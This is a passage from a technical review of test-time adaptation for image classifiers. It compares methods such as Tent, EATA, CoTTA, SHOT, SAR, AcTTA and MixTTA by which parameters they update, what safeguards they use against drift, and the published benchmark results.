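Here ωᵢ is the Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly parameter i affects the model's predictions on source-like data. If the entropy gradient for parameter i stays constant with magnitude g, the parameter stops at a distance of g/(2λωᵢ) from its original value. With λ = 2,000 and g = 0.1, a parameter with ω = 0.01 can move by 0.0025, and one with ω = 0.0001 can move by 0.25. This limit holds for a stream of any length, as long as the gradient doesn't grow.

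Estimating ω requires some images like those in the source data, which the fully test-time setting does not provide. Kim and colleagues therefore omit the penalty and keep only the image selection.

The selection can also be too strict. In the 256-batch test, a reimplementation of EATA gave almost the same results as new statistics alone. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* attributes this to the reliability filter, but the redundancy filter is a more likely cause. It discarded a picture if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average exceeded 0.05. When the average is spread evenly over ten classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√10 (about 0.32), so the filter discards everything. With 1,000 classes, the minimum is about 0.03, and the same threshold lets some confident predictions through. This test therefore reveals little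 about how well EATA's safeguards work.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) takes the opposite approach with CoTTA, which updates every weight. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher whose predictions serve as the student's targets. For each batch:

1. The teacher predicts the classes, averaging over altered copies of the pictures where necessary.
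2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's predictions.
3. Each teacher weight θ′ moves slightly towards the corresponding student weight θ: θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.
4. A random fraction of the student's weights returns to its original values.

With α = 0.99, a single bad student update enters the teacher at 1% of its size. Restoration limits drift much as EATA's penalty does. If every step pushes a weight by δ in the same direction, and the weight has a 1% chance of being restored at each step, its expected displacement levels off at about 99δ instead of growing indefinitely.

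### Long streams compared

Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren (2022), in *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, compared Tent with CoTTA on two datasets of uncorrupted pictures. CORe50 shows 50 household objects in eleven indoor and outdoor settings, and DomainNet-126 shows 126 classes as photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. They took a ResNet-50 trained on some of the settings or styles and adapted it to the others in one pass, without a reset. The table gives the average accuracy over the new settings or styles, calculated from their results, and the drop in accuracy on source pictures afterwards.

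| Source and target | New statistics only | Tent | CoTTA | Source drop, Tent | Source drop, CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor to indoor | 58.4% | 68.8% | 62.5% | 1.9 points | 0.1 points |
| One setting to ten others | 57.5% | 62.0% | 61.5% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Photographs to other styles | 55.1% | 58.4% | 58.6% | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Paintings to other styles | 60.8% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 5.4 points | 13.4 points |

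CoTTA's full-model update caused more forgetting in three of the four tests, most of all after training on paintings. It did so even though restoration returned each weight to its original value about once every ten steps in both DomainNet tests. Kerssies and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of weights that CoTTA changes. They also acknowledge that they set CoTTA's averaging to adapt quickly in some of the short tests, which increased forgetting.

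The ranking changed when they repeated the stream from photographs to the other styles several times. Tent, which updates only γ and β and has no safeguards, deteriorated quickly. CoTTA, which updates every weight but has safeguards, kept improving and exceeded Tent's best accuracy. Tent's forgetting also accelerated, while CoTTA's grew slowly and steadily.

Kerssies and colleagues note that they did not try lower learning rates for Tent in the repeated stream. They had tuned its rate of 0.0001 for a single pass, and they found that Tent needed careful tuning for each experiment and its length. They also changed the standard version of CoTTA by switching off the altered copies, which had lowered accuracy.

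*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100-C, where CoTTA gained only moderately at first but overtook the other methods late in the stream. On both CIFAR benchmarks, CoTTA did better when it adapted to the corruptions in sequence than when it was reset to the original model before each one, while most other methods did worse. EATA still had the highest average accuracy, so a restricted update with safeguards also works well when corruptions change.

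Rusak and colleagues collected published results on ImageNet-C, including an mCE of 51.2% for EATA without any reset. Their own tuned entropy minimization reached a similar 51.6%, but it had an easier task because it adapted to one fixed corruption at a time.

### Returning to the original model

Resetting the whole model is the simplest way to limit accumulated changes. If an operator knows when conditions change, a reset at that point removes whatever the model learned from the old conditions. Kerssies and colleagues note that such resets improved Tent considerably in the original CoTTA experiments, but they did not use them in their own work because a deployed system receives no signal when conditions change.

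*RDumb* (2023) proposes resetting at regular intervals instead, and uses this simple rule to challenge claims of progress in continual adaptation. The rule needs no signal and works with any parameter set. For example, with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, resetting every 250 batches keeps a scale from moving more than about 0.25, which is roughly the distance at which Tent still worked in the 256-batch stream.

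Resetting the model discards useful updates along with harmful ones. In the MEMO experiment, resetting after every picture kept the full-model update from failing on ImageNet-C, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 6.5 points when only the first two layers were updated. Resetting less often discards less useful adaptation, but *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after each of RDumb's resets, and argues that no single interval is likely to suit every stream. The paper also finds that several newer methods with an averaged teacher have problems over long runs, on artistic pictures as well as corrupted ones. An averaged teacher slows drift but has no fixed anchor, so if the student keeps moving in one direction, the teacher eventually follows.

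### Parameter set, step size or safeguards

Updating only γ and β does not by itself keep Tent stable. With batches of 128, raising the learning rate to ten times its best value increased the error on CIFAR-100-C by 16 points, although Tent updated only γ and β at both rates. Within that experiment, stability is better predicted by how far the parameters move, which depends on the step size and the number of steps since the last reset. However, no distance is safe for every stream. On DomainNet, Tent deteriorated at a learning rate of 0.0001 with only about 120 batches per cycle, probably because more of its predictions were wrong from the start.

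The choice of which parameters to update still matters at a given learning rate. On ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate in both cases and got 1.8% accuracy when they updated all weights and 49.0% when they updated only the first block. A lower rate would probably have prevented the collapse, but the remaining gap on CIFAR-10-C suggests that tuning would not have made the two equal. Restricting the update therefore leaves more room for error in the learning rate, which is useful when there are no labels to tune it with.

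When a stream has no known end, small update steps only delay harmful parameter drift. Stability then requires a mechanism that keeps pulling the parameters back toward their original values, such as EATA's penalty, CoTTA's restoration or a periodic reset. Each of these can be applied to γ and β alone or to the full model. The comparisons between Tent and CoTTA change both the parameter set and the safeguards, so they cannot show how much restricting updates to γ and β adds once such a mechanism is in place. Running CoTTA on γ and β alone, with a separately tuned learning rate, would isolate that effect.

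## Where updating more of the network works better

In two published comparisons, updating more of the network worked better than updating only γ and β. In one, a convolutional network trained on computer-rendered objects had to recognize real ones. In the other, a vision transformer had to classify corrupted photographs. Updating the full model did worse than updating only scale and shift in the ResNet-50 comparison, but that comparison differs from these two in more than the choice of parameters.

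### From rendered objects to real ones

The VisDA-C benchmark has 12 object classes, with renderings of 3D models for training and pictures of real scenes for testing. Wang and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 with an error of 56.1% on the real pictures. Tent's usual update reduced the error to 45.6%, while updating every layer except the classifier head reduced it to 39.6%.

This result is strong evidence against the restriction because Tent's developers reported it and apparently kept Tent's loss. But it compares only a single run of each kind. Wang and colleagues give no figure for new statistics alone, and they don't say whether they tuned the learning rate separately for the wider update.

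In a standard ResNet-50 with 12 classes, the head has 24,588 of about 23.5 million weights, so freezing it excludes only 0.1% of the network from the update. Yet the same paper reports that updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model. Either freezing the head makes a large difference, or VisDA-C differs from the datasets on which Wang and colleagues tried the full update.

They took their choice of layers from SHOT, a method that Jian Liang, Dapeng Hu and Jiashi Feng presented in 2020. The head contains the class boundaries that the network learned from the source data. SHOT keeps these boundaries fixed and trains the feature extractor so that target features fall clearly on one side or the other. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, describe its loss as a sum of three terms:

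L = L_ent + L_div + λL_PL.

L_ent is the average prediction entropy, as in Tent. L_PL penalizes disagreement with pseudo-labels. The diversity term is

L_div = Σ p̂ log p̂,

where p̂ is the average probability of a class over the target data. With 12 classes, a network that assigns every picture to one class with certainty has L_ent = 0 and L_div = 0. A network that is equally certain but spreads its predictions evenly has L_ent = 0 and L_div = −2.48. Collapse therefore no longer minimizes the loss.

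This protection relies on the classes being about equally common. Suppose 90% of the target pictures belong to the first of two classes. If the model classifies every picture correctly and with certainty, L_div is −0.33. An even split lowers it to −0.69, so the diversity term rewards moving 40% of the pictures into the wrong class.

SHOT first passes the whole target set through the network to compute an average feature vector for each class, and uses these averages to assign pseudo-labels. It then trains the feature extractor for several epochs. Wang and colleagues note that SHOT also alters the original training, which the fully test-time setting does not allow. They obtained their 39.6% error by adopting only SHOT's choice of which layers to update, and they acknowledge that the full method can reach a lower error with more computation and tuning.

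### A vision transformer adapted by self-distillation

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a feature vector, called a token. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and fully connected layers process each token separately. Rusak and colleagues adapted ViT-S/16, a small transformer with about as many weights as a ResNet-50, to the 15 test corruptions of ImageNet-C.

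| Weights updated | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| Affine parameters | 51.8% |
| Bottleneck layers | 46.8% |
| Linear layers | 45.2% |
| All weights | 43.5% |

(The bottleneck layers are probably narrow trainable layers inserted into the frozen network, since Rusak and colleagues cite work by Neil Houlsby and colleagues from 2019 that adapts transformers in this way.)

The standard ViT-S/16 has 25 normalization layers with 384 features each. Their 19,200 scales and shifts make up about 0.1% of the network's parameters, yet updating only these gained 10.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the full update. This gain came from gradients alone, because layer normalization has no stored statistics to replace.

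Rusak and colleagues used the loss from DINO, a self-distillation method that Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead of prediction entropy. Like CoTTA, DINO trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. It shows the two networks different crops of the same picture. It also subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs to keep any single output from dominating, much as SHOT's diversity term keeps any single class from dominating.

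This transformer had learned its weights with the same loss, so adapting it meant continuing its training on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 trained with labels has never minimized entropy as its only objective. The table's ranking is therefore good evidence that a transformer can benefit from updating all its weights without labels, but weak evidence that entropy minimization would give the same benefit.

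DINO's loss acts on outputs other than the ImageNet class scores, so the classifier that produces those scores presumably received no gradient even when "all weights" were updated. On VisDA-C, Wang and colleagues deliberately froze the classifier. In both successful wide updates, the classifier therefore could not change to enlarge its scores or favour common classes. A fixed classifier is only a partial safeguard, because the feature extractor can still enlarge its features. But it may explain part of the disagreement with the ResNet-50 comparison, where the full update included the classifier.

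### A transformer that did not benefit

A more recent experiment seems to contradict the result for ViT-S/16. In *ProtoTTA*, Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) adapted ProtoViT, a transformer that recognizes 200 bird species by comparing parts of a picture with learned examples, called prototypes. They tested it on 13 types of corruption at the highest severity. Updating only the layer normalization gave 59.41% accuracy, and also updating the bias terms in the attention layers gave 60.12%. Updating all adaptable parameters gave 51.86%, which they call collapse and attribute to forgetting.

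The reported figures suggest instead that updating the whole network barely changed the model. The unadapted model had an average accuracy of 51.9%, with a standard deviation of 13.0 points across corruptions and a range from 36.5% to 71.0%. The run that updated everything had a standard deviation of 13.03 points and a range from 36.49% to 71.06%. A damaged model would be unlikely to match the original so closely.

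Abootorabi and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and about 43 batches per corruption, so a weight could move by roughly 0.04. Transformer weights commonly start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so changes that large should have noticeably raised or lowered accuracy. The run more likely changed the model very little, perhaps because of a programming error or because it made few updates.

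Even a sound result would not be directly comparable with the one for ViT-S/16, because the losses differ. Abootorabi and colleagues map each prototype's similarity to a number s between 0 and 1 and minimize

−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

for the prototypes of the predicted species. This pushes each similarity towards 0 or 1. If the predicted species is wrong, the update can strengthen the wrong prototypes, whereas DINO's loss uses no predicted class.

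ProtoViT also adapted to less data, about 5,500 pictures per corruption (28 per species), while each corrupted version of ImageNet has 50,000 (50 per class). Batch size is a less convincing explanation, because the batches of 128 were as large as those in the ResNet-50 comparison and layer normalization does not need a batch to compute its statistics.

### What γ and β control in each kind of normalization layer

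Batch normalization gives each channel's output a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ| over the batch, whatever the corruption did to the channel's input. If noise raises a channel by the same amount in every picture, standardization removes the increase before γ and β are applied.

Group normalization does not remove such a change. Suppose a group has four channels with constant values of 2, 0, 0 and −2, which become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 after standardization. If a corruption adds 2 to the second channel, the standardized values become 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so all four channels change. The size of these changes depends on the values in each picture, so no single γ and β can undo them for all pictures. But a corruption that halves every value in the group has no effect, because the layer standardizes each picture separately.

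Rusak and colleagues compared batch and group normalization in WRN-26-1, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10-C. With batch normalization, entropy minimization reduced the error from 25.8% to 13.1%. With group normalization, the error started lower, at 18.6%, but only fell to 18.0%. (One of their tables gives 18.4% instead, apparently because it swaps the columns for the two losses.) They conclude that adapting the affine parameters works better with batch normalization than with group normalization.

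Most of this difference probably comes from the statistics, not from γ and β. Their results for three related networks with batch normalization separate the two effects:

| Network | No adaptation | New statistics | New statistics and entropy over γ and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-26-16 | 24.2% | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| WRN-28-10 | 26.5% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| WRN-40-2, trained with heavy augmentation | 11.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |

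WRN-26-16 is the network most similar to WRN-26-1, with the same depth but wider layers, and new statistics account for 92% of its improvement. If the share were the same in WRN-26-1, 11.7 of its 12.7 points would come from the statistics and only 1.0 from the gradient updates, close to the 0.6 points gained with group normalization. Rusak and colleagues also tried updating all weights of the network with group normalization, which worked less well than updating γ and β. A weak result for scale and shift therefore does not imply that updating more of the network will work better.

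Gradient updates can account for much more of the improvement than they do on CIFAR. A ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion weakly labelled images had an mCE of 51.7% on ImageNet-C. Recomputing the normalization statistics left it at 51.8%, and adding entropy minimization over γ and β reduced it to 40.8%. In a ResNet-50 with group normalization, also trained on a large image collection, entropy minimization raised the mCE from 55.0% to 56.4%. The two networks differ in size and training data as well as normalization, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the opposite results.

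Layer normalization standardizes each token across its features, and all tokens share the same γ and β. In a standard vision transformer, one such layer comes before the attention step and another before the pair of fully connected layers. For two tokens x̄ᵢ and x̄ⱼ, attention computes a query and a key,

q = W_Q(Γx̄ᵢ + β) and k = W_K(Γx̄ⱼ + β),

and their product q · k determines how much information passes between the tokens. The same γ enters both. Doubling it for one feature quadruples the part of the product in which that feature meets itself, and also doubles the feature's contribution to the information that attention passes on. An update of W_Q could change the queries and leave everything else in that layer as it was.

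Two of the six weight matrices in each transformer block, the output matrix of attention and the second fully connected matrix, have no normalization layer directly before or after them. They contain about 42% of the block's weights. In a ResNet-50, every convolution has its own normalization layer. Updating only γ and β is therefore more restrictive in a transformer, which could explain why updating the linear layers of ViT-S/16 brought it within two points of the full update. Tent can still work in networks that use attention. Wang and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-100-C, it lowered the error of two self-attention networks with batch normalization by 3.0 and 2.6 points more than updating the normalization statistics alone.

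### Vision-language and text models

CLIP, which compares a picture's features with text descriptions of the classes, has more parts that can be adapted. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 methods in a common code base. The table shows average accuracy for some of them. The natural shifts include new photographs, sketches and artistic renditions, and the specialized datasets cover subjects such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images.

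| Method | Parameters updated | Natural shifts | Specialized datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 57.55% | 64.29% | 26.94% |
| SAR | Normalization layers | 57.47% | 63.93% | 31.62% |
| DeYO | Normalization layers | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |
| BATCLIP | Parameters in image and text encoders | 57.46% | 64.10% | 30.91% |
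| TPT | Vectors in the text prompt | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | A shift for each class's text vector | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |

On corrupted images, DeYO does 8 points better than Tent, although both adapt the normalization layers. DeYO selects its evidence more carefully, using local patches of each image. BATCLIP updates more of the model and does better than Tent, but worse than SAR and DeYO. Huang and colleagues infer that a better loss and better evidence help more than a wider update. This is plausible, but BATCLIP also changes the loss, so the table does not isolate the effect of the wider update.

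The ranking is different on natural shifts, where the normalization-layer methods gain less than one point and TPS gains almost six. CLIP's text vectors act as a classifier head, and in the ResNet-50 comparison, updating the head brought no improvement over new statistics alone. But TPS and TPT adapt very differently from the methods in that comparison. They make many altered views of each picture and keep only the most confident ones. For TPS, this selection adds about 7.8 points, while gradient steps after the first add less than 0.8. ZERO, which takes a vote among such views without any update, reaches 60.93% on natural shifts, one point more than TPT.

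These CLIP results agree with a finding by Collin Burns and Jacob Steinhardt, which Huang and colleagues cite. Burns and Steinhardt found that aligning normalized features helps most when a shift changes local image statistics, as noise and blur do, and much less when the change is more abstract. For example, rescaling each feature may not correct for the differences between a sketch of a dog and a photograph of one.

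Updating only a small set of parameters does not guarantee stability in CLIP either. TPT changes a few vectors in the text prompt and normally resets them after each image. When Huang and colleagues removed the reset, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

For text, Abootorabi and colleagues took a review classifier trained on Yelp and tested it on Amazon reviews with artificial spelling errors. Tent lowered the classifier's average accuracy from 80.81% to 80.08%, while their method raised it to 81.33%. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Several of the individual accuracies, such as 81.3%, 87.5% and 90.6%, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests some tests used as few as 32 reviews.

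### Whether a larger shift calls for a wider update

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of SHOT's parameter choice on VisDA-C to the larger domain shift. The size of the shift cannot fully explain why wider updates help, since one also helped ViT-S/16 on ImageNet-C, where updating only γ and β worked best for a ResNet-50. Updating only γ and β can also help when image style changes considerably. On ImageNet-D, Rusak and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's error this way from 76.0% to 63.6% on clip art and from 82.0% to 73.0% on sketches. On rough line drawings, where the error was already 99.2%, adaptation raised it to 99.8%.

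Tent also failed when Wang and colleagues adapted a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, raising the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on both kinds of images, with labels for the handwritten digits, reached an error of 38.7%. When most predictions are wrong, updating more weights gives entropy minimization more ways to reinforce those errors, so access to source data may matter more than how many weights are updated.

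Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun compared SHOT and Tent on EEG recordings of brain activity. They took four large networks pretrained on scalp recordings and used them to identify sleep stages from electrodes in the ear. SHOT, which updates the whole encoder, lowered balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) by 0.0 to 6.8 percentage points, and Tent lowered it by 0.1 to 6.4 points. T3A, which adjusts only the class prototypes, raised it by 2.2 to 4.8 points for three of the networks and lowered it by 0.5 points for the fourth.

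SHOT's diversity term may have contributed to its losses, because people do not spend equal time in each sleep stage. The shift was also smaller than the change of electrodes suggests, because Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun had trained each classifier head on labelled ear recordings from other patients before adaptation. Only the patients changed between that training and the test.

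## Other small parameter sets: biases, activations, channel mixing and selected layers

Small parameter sets other than scale (γ) and shift (β) can also adapt a network, and some have worked better in several published comparisons. Most of these comparisons also change the learning rate or the layers that adapt. Accounting for those differences weakens the case for replacing γ and β, but also the case for updating them in every layer.

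### Biases and activation functions

BitFit, which Elad Ben Zaken, Shauli Ravfogel and Yoav Goldberg introduced in 2021, trains only the bias terms of a language model, which are under 0.1% of its weights. When labelled examples are few, it often performs nearly as well as training the whole model. Cai and colleagues recommend training biases on small devices because it saves memory. Minimizing entropy is riskier than training on labels, because it can push a shift towards whichever class is most common in the batch.

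One test-time result for shifts alone comes from AcTTA, the method in which Kim and colleagues adapt activation functions. They replace the usual activation φ, which is ReLU or its smoother relative GELU, with

g(x) = φ(x − c) + [λ⁻ + (λ⁺ − λ⁻) s(x − c)] (x − c),

where s is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 around zero. The centre c moves the threshold, λ⁺ changes the slope well above it, and λ⁻ changes the slope well below it. All three start at 0, so the network initially behaves as before. ReLU passes no gradient where its input is negative, and a nonzero λ⁻ lets some through.

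The table gives error rates at the highest corruption severity for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10-C and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet-C.

| Parameters trained | Learning rate | WideResNet-28 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.52% | 62.10% |
| γ, β (Tent) | Standard | 18.51% | 53.85% |
| γ, β, c | Standard | 18.21% | 53.89% |
| γ, β, λ⁺, λ⁻, c | Standard | 18.06% | 52.37% |
| λ⁺, λ⁻, c | Tenfold | 17.03% | 55.30% |
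| λ⁺, c | Tenfold | 17.15% | 60.88% |
| λ⁻, c | Tenfold | 17.21% | 55.58% |
| c | Tenfold | 17.50% | 61.56% |

On the convolutional network, the best result came from freezing γ and β and training only the activation. Kim and colleagues conclude that such networks should rely mainly on activation parameters. But for a ReLU that follows a normalization layer, two of the three new parameters do nothing that γ and β cannot do. If λ⁻ stays at 0 and the sigmoid is steep, then

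g(γx̄ + β) = (1 + λ⁺) ReLU(γx̄ + β − c) = ReLU(γ′x̄ + β′),

with γ′ = (1 + λ⁺)γ and β′ = (1 + λ⁺)(β − c). For example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, setting λ⁺ to 0.1 and c to 0.2 has the same effect as changing γ to 1.1 and β to −0.22. Training c alone is therefore a bias-only update, and training c and λ⁺ is an update of scale and shift under other names. That pair reached 17.15%, which is 1.36 of the 1.48 points by which AcTTA beat Tent. Only the remaining 0.12 points require λ⁻, which adds a response that scale and shift cannot produce.

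Most of the gain probably comes from two other differences from Tent, a learning rate ten times as high and the choice of layers. We can infer the layers from the parameter counts. AcTTA has 3,408 parameters in this network, or three for each of 1,136 channels, and the first eight of the 25 normalization layers in a standard WideResNet-28-10 have exactly 1,136 channels. (Kim and colleagues describe their default as adapting half the depth.) The bias-only run thus changed 1,136 shifts in early layers and had a lower error than Tent, which changed 17,952 scales and shifts throughout the network.

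The table also contains a small test of step size. Training c alongside β doesn't let the network compute any new function, because both only move the threshold. Their gradients are equal and opposite, so with the Adam optimizer the threshold moves twice as far per step. The error still fell from 18.51% to 18.21%. A more useful test would be to run Tent on only the first eight layers at the tenfold rate. If the algebra holds in practice, the error should be close to 17.15%.

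On CIFAR-100-C, with a 40-layer WideResNet and batches of 128, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 increased Tent's error by 16 points but reduced AcTTA's from 37.61% to 34.56%. At the standard rate of 0.001, AcTTA is worse than Tent, whose error is 35.25%. When each method uses its better rate, AcTTA's error is only 0.7 points lower. Kim and colleagues attribute AcTTA's tolerance of large steps to the gradient that λ⁻ allows below the threshold. However, the run that trained only c also tolerated the higher rate, even though it kept the ordinary ReLU, which has no gradient there, so a likelier reason is that the later layers were not updated.

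Their test of depth supports this. They trained the activations in the first part of each network and varied how far that part extended.

| Activations trained | WideResNet-40, CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 36.17% | 67.67% | 56.29% |
| First 25% | 35.14% | 67.02% | 51.40% |
| First 50% | 34.05% | 65.89% | 52.47% |
| First 75% | 35.13% | 63.45% | 57.81% |
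| All | 44.97% | 63.47% | 65.84% |
| Tent, for comparison | 35.25% | 66.50% | 53.85% |

In the WideResNet-40, training every activation gave a higher error than the 39.51% from re-estimating the statistics alone. In the transformer, it was worse than not adapting. The ResNet-50, however, did best when three quarters or more of its activations were trained. No single depth suits all three networks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the best depth is hard to know in advance.

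Restricting changes to the early layers may also reduce forgetting. When the WideResNet-40 adapted to 15 corruptions in sequence without a reset, the average error was 34.89% with AcTTA and 40.87% with Tent. Afterwards, the error on clean images was 28.32% with AcTTA and 48.40% with Tent, compared with 27.47% when only the normalization statistics were updated.

The bias-only result did not hold for the transformer, where training c reduced the error by only half a point. There, GELU follows a fully connected layer rather than a normalization layer, so c changes the fully connected layer's bias, not β. The result therefore provides little evidence about updating only the β of layer normalization. The runs were also short, with 5,000 images per corruption, or 40 batches. λ⁻ helped most. Adding it to c reduced the error by 6 points, and adding it to Tent's γ and β reduced the error by 1.5 points.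 Because λ⁻ changes the shape of the activation, AcTTA can make changes in this network that scale and shift cannot express.

Kim and colleagues also varied how many units share each set of activation parameters. Using one set per layer, or 24 numbers, reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C to 18.78%, from 20.61% with new statistics alone. This was most of the gain that Tent's gradient updates achieved with 17,952 parameters. Using a separate set for every position in every feature map, or 3.5 million numbers, gave an error of 58.80%, worse than no adaptation. Adam moves each parameter by nearly the same amount, so changing a million thresholds separately can alter the predictions far more than changing a thousand. Kim and colleagues did not report retuning the learning rate for each version.

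AcTTA updates fewer parameters than Tent, but on the WideResNet-28 it needed more memory (6,249 MiB versus 4,013 MiB) and more time per batch (165 milliseconds versus 113 milliseconds).

### Choosing which normalization layers adapt

Some methods keep γ and β but update them in only part of the network. SAR, which Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues introduced in 2023, freezes the last normalization layers: those in the last of four stages in a ResNet-50, and those in the last three of twelve blocks in a ViT-B/16. It also makes two changes to how the rest learn. It skips pictures with high prediction entropy, and it computes the gradient at a slightly worse point,

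θ + ρ ∇H/‖∇H‖,

where ρ is a small distance. It then applies that gradient to the original parameters θ, which favours solutions where entropy stays low when the parameters change a little.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Jung and colleagues measured the transformer's average accuracy as 56.7% with SAR and 51.2% with Tent. Most of the difference came from the snow and frost corruptions. On snow, Tent fell to 18.1% while SAR reached 57.0%. SAR differs from Tent in three ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of freezing the late layers.

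A comparison within the same paper better isolates the effect of layer choice. DeYO and ReCAP, a newer method of the same kind, also adapt only γ and β. By default, each updates 27,648 parameters in the transformer, equal to the number of scales and shifts in nine blocks. When Jung and colleagues extended both methods to all twelve blocks, or 36,864 parameters, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.1% for DeYO and from 64.0% to 62.4% for ReCAP.

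So adding the last three blocks hurt performance, even though the type of parameter stayed the same. But these averages cover 15 corruptions, so a 25-point drop on just one would lower the average by 1.7 points, and Jung and colleagues do not report results for each corruption with twelve blocks. They also do not mention retuning the learning rate for the larger set. Freezing the late layers may improve adaptation generally or only make an occasional collapse less likely.

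SAR still collapses in harder conditions. Hwang and colleagues adapted a group-normalized ResNet-50 one image at a time. When the model was reset before each corruption, Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy and SAR averaged 35.9%. Without resets, Tent averaged 1.3% and SAR 12.7%, with SAR's accuracy falling from 44.5% on the third corruption to below 2% by the tenth.

Lee and colleagues found, using labelled data, that the best layers to update depend on the type of shift, which a fixed list of layers cannot take into account. GALA, the rule in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, chooses layers during adaptation. It favours layers whose proposed step points in a similar direction to their movement so far, on the assumption that steps in conflicting directions are mostly noise. But this agreement does not prove that an update is useful, because a model drifting towards predicting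 a single class also moves steadily in one direction.

Fisher information, which EATA's penalty uses to measure sensitivity, can also guide the choice of layers to update. LAW, one of the methods Hu and colleagues compare, estimates it for each layer from the test pictures and uses it to set the learning rates. Layers that strongly affect the predictions learn faster, and the rest hardly change. EATA instead holds sensitive parameters in place. This difference makes sense in part because EATA measures sensitivity on source-like pictures, while LAW measures it on new ones to find where learning has an effect. But the same layer can be important for both kinds of pictures, and sensitivity alone doesn't determine whether it should adapt.

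### Mixing channels

Selecting layers leaves the diagonal form of the scale unchanged, so each normalization layer still treats its channels separately. Jung and colleagues' method, MixTTA, adds a term that mixes them:

y = γ ⊙ x + (AB)ᵀx + β.

Here x contains the standardized features, ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own scale, A is a C × r matrix, and B is an r × C matrix. With C = 768 and r = 4, the new term has 6,144 parameters per layer, compared with 589,824 for a full mixing matrix. B starts at zero, so adaptation begins from the same network as Tent. In the earlier example of a leak between two channels, a rank-1 term with A = (1, 0)ᵀ and B = (0, −0.5) is enough, since it subtracts half of the first channel from the second.

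Two projections constrain the new term. The first stops it from duplicating γ. If aᵢ is row i of A and bᵢ is column i of B, the term scales channel i by aᵢ · bᵢ. Before each forward pass, the method therefore removes the part of bᵢ that points along aᵢ:

bᵢ ← bᵢ − (aᵢ · bᵢ/‖aᵢ‖²) aᵢ.

For aᵢ = (1, 0) and bᵢ = (0.3, 0.4), this leaves bᵢ = (0, 0.4), and the product is zero.

The second projection counters a feedback loop. The gradient of A depends on B and the gradient of B depends on A, so a direction that is already strong in both grows faster than others. At each step, the method finds the unit direction u in which the r mixed features Aᵀx vary most, and multiplies the gradients by I − 0.9uuᵀ, which reduces their component along u to a tenth. When Jung and colleagues left this projection out on snow with very uneven class frequencies, accuracy dropped sharply at the same time as one direction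 came to dominate the features.

The argument for the mixing term is that corruption changes the relations between channels. The evidence is the size of the difference between two covariance matrices of each image's features after a normalization layer, one with corruption and one without. This difference grows with severity and is largest in early layers. But covariance also depends on the scale of each channel. If two channels have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, doubling the first channel gives a difference of 3.1, although their correlation is still 0.5 and Tent could undo the change with one γ. Removing their correlation completely, which Tent can't undo, gives a difference of only 0.7. The measurement therefore shows that features change most in early layers, but not how much of the change requires mixing.

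MixTTA nevertheless raised Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.2% to 55.2%. The table shows the corruptions that changed most.

| Corruption | Tent | Tent with MixTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.6% | 47.9% |
| Shot noise | 42.8% | 38.7% |
| Impulse noise | 45.2% | 41.3% |
| Snow | 18.1% | 57.2% |
| Frost | 21.2% | 41.6% |

Snow and frost, the two corruptions on which Tent did worst, account for nearly all of the improvement. The average gain over the other 13 corruptions is about 0.1 points. SAR, which does not mix channels, did as well as Tent with MixTTA on snow and better on frost. Adding MixTTA to SAR raised its average by only 0.5 points. Tent's improvement therefore comes mainly from avoiding collapse, which does not require a richer transformation.

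The result for EATA is better evidence for mixing because EATA did not collapse on any corruption. MixTTA improved its accuracy on all 15, raising the average from 61.7% to 63.5%. ReCAP gained 0.9 points, with a small loss on only one corruption. One would expect modest gains across nearly all corruptions if a corruption disturbs the relations between channels and the new term partly restores them.

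The results at different ranks cast some doubt on this explanation. With r = 1, aᵢ and bᵢ are single numbers whose product is zero only if one of them is zero, so the first projection removes almost the entire mixing term. Yet Tent with a rank-1 module averaged 53.7%, 2.5 points more than plain Tent. Either those runs omitted the projection, or part of the gain comes from something other than mixing, perhaps chance. Tent is so close to collapse on some corruptions that small differences between runs can matter, and the rank-4 average had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three seeds.

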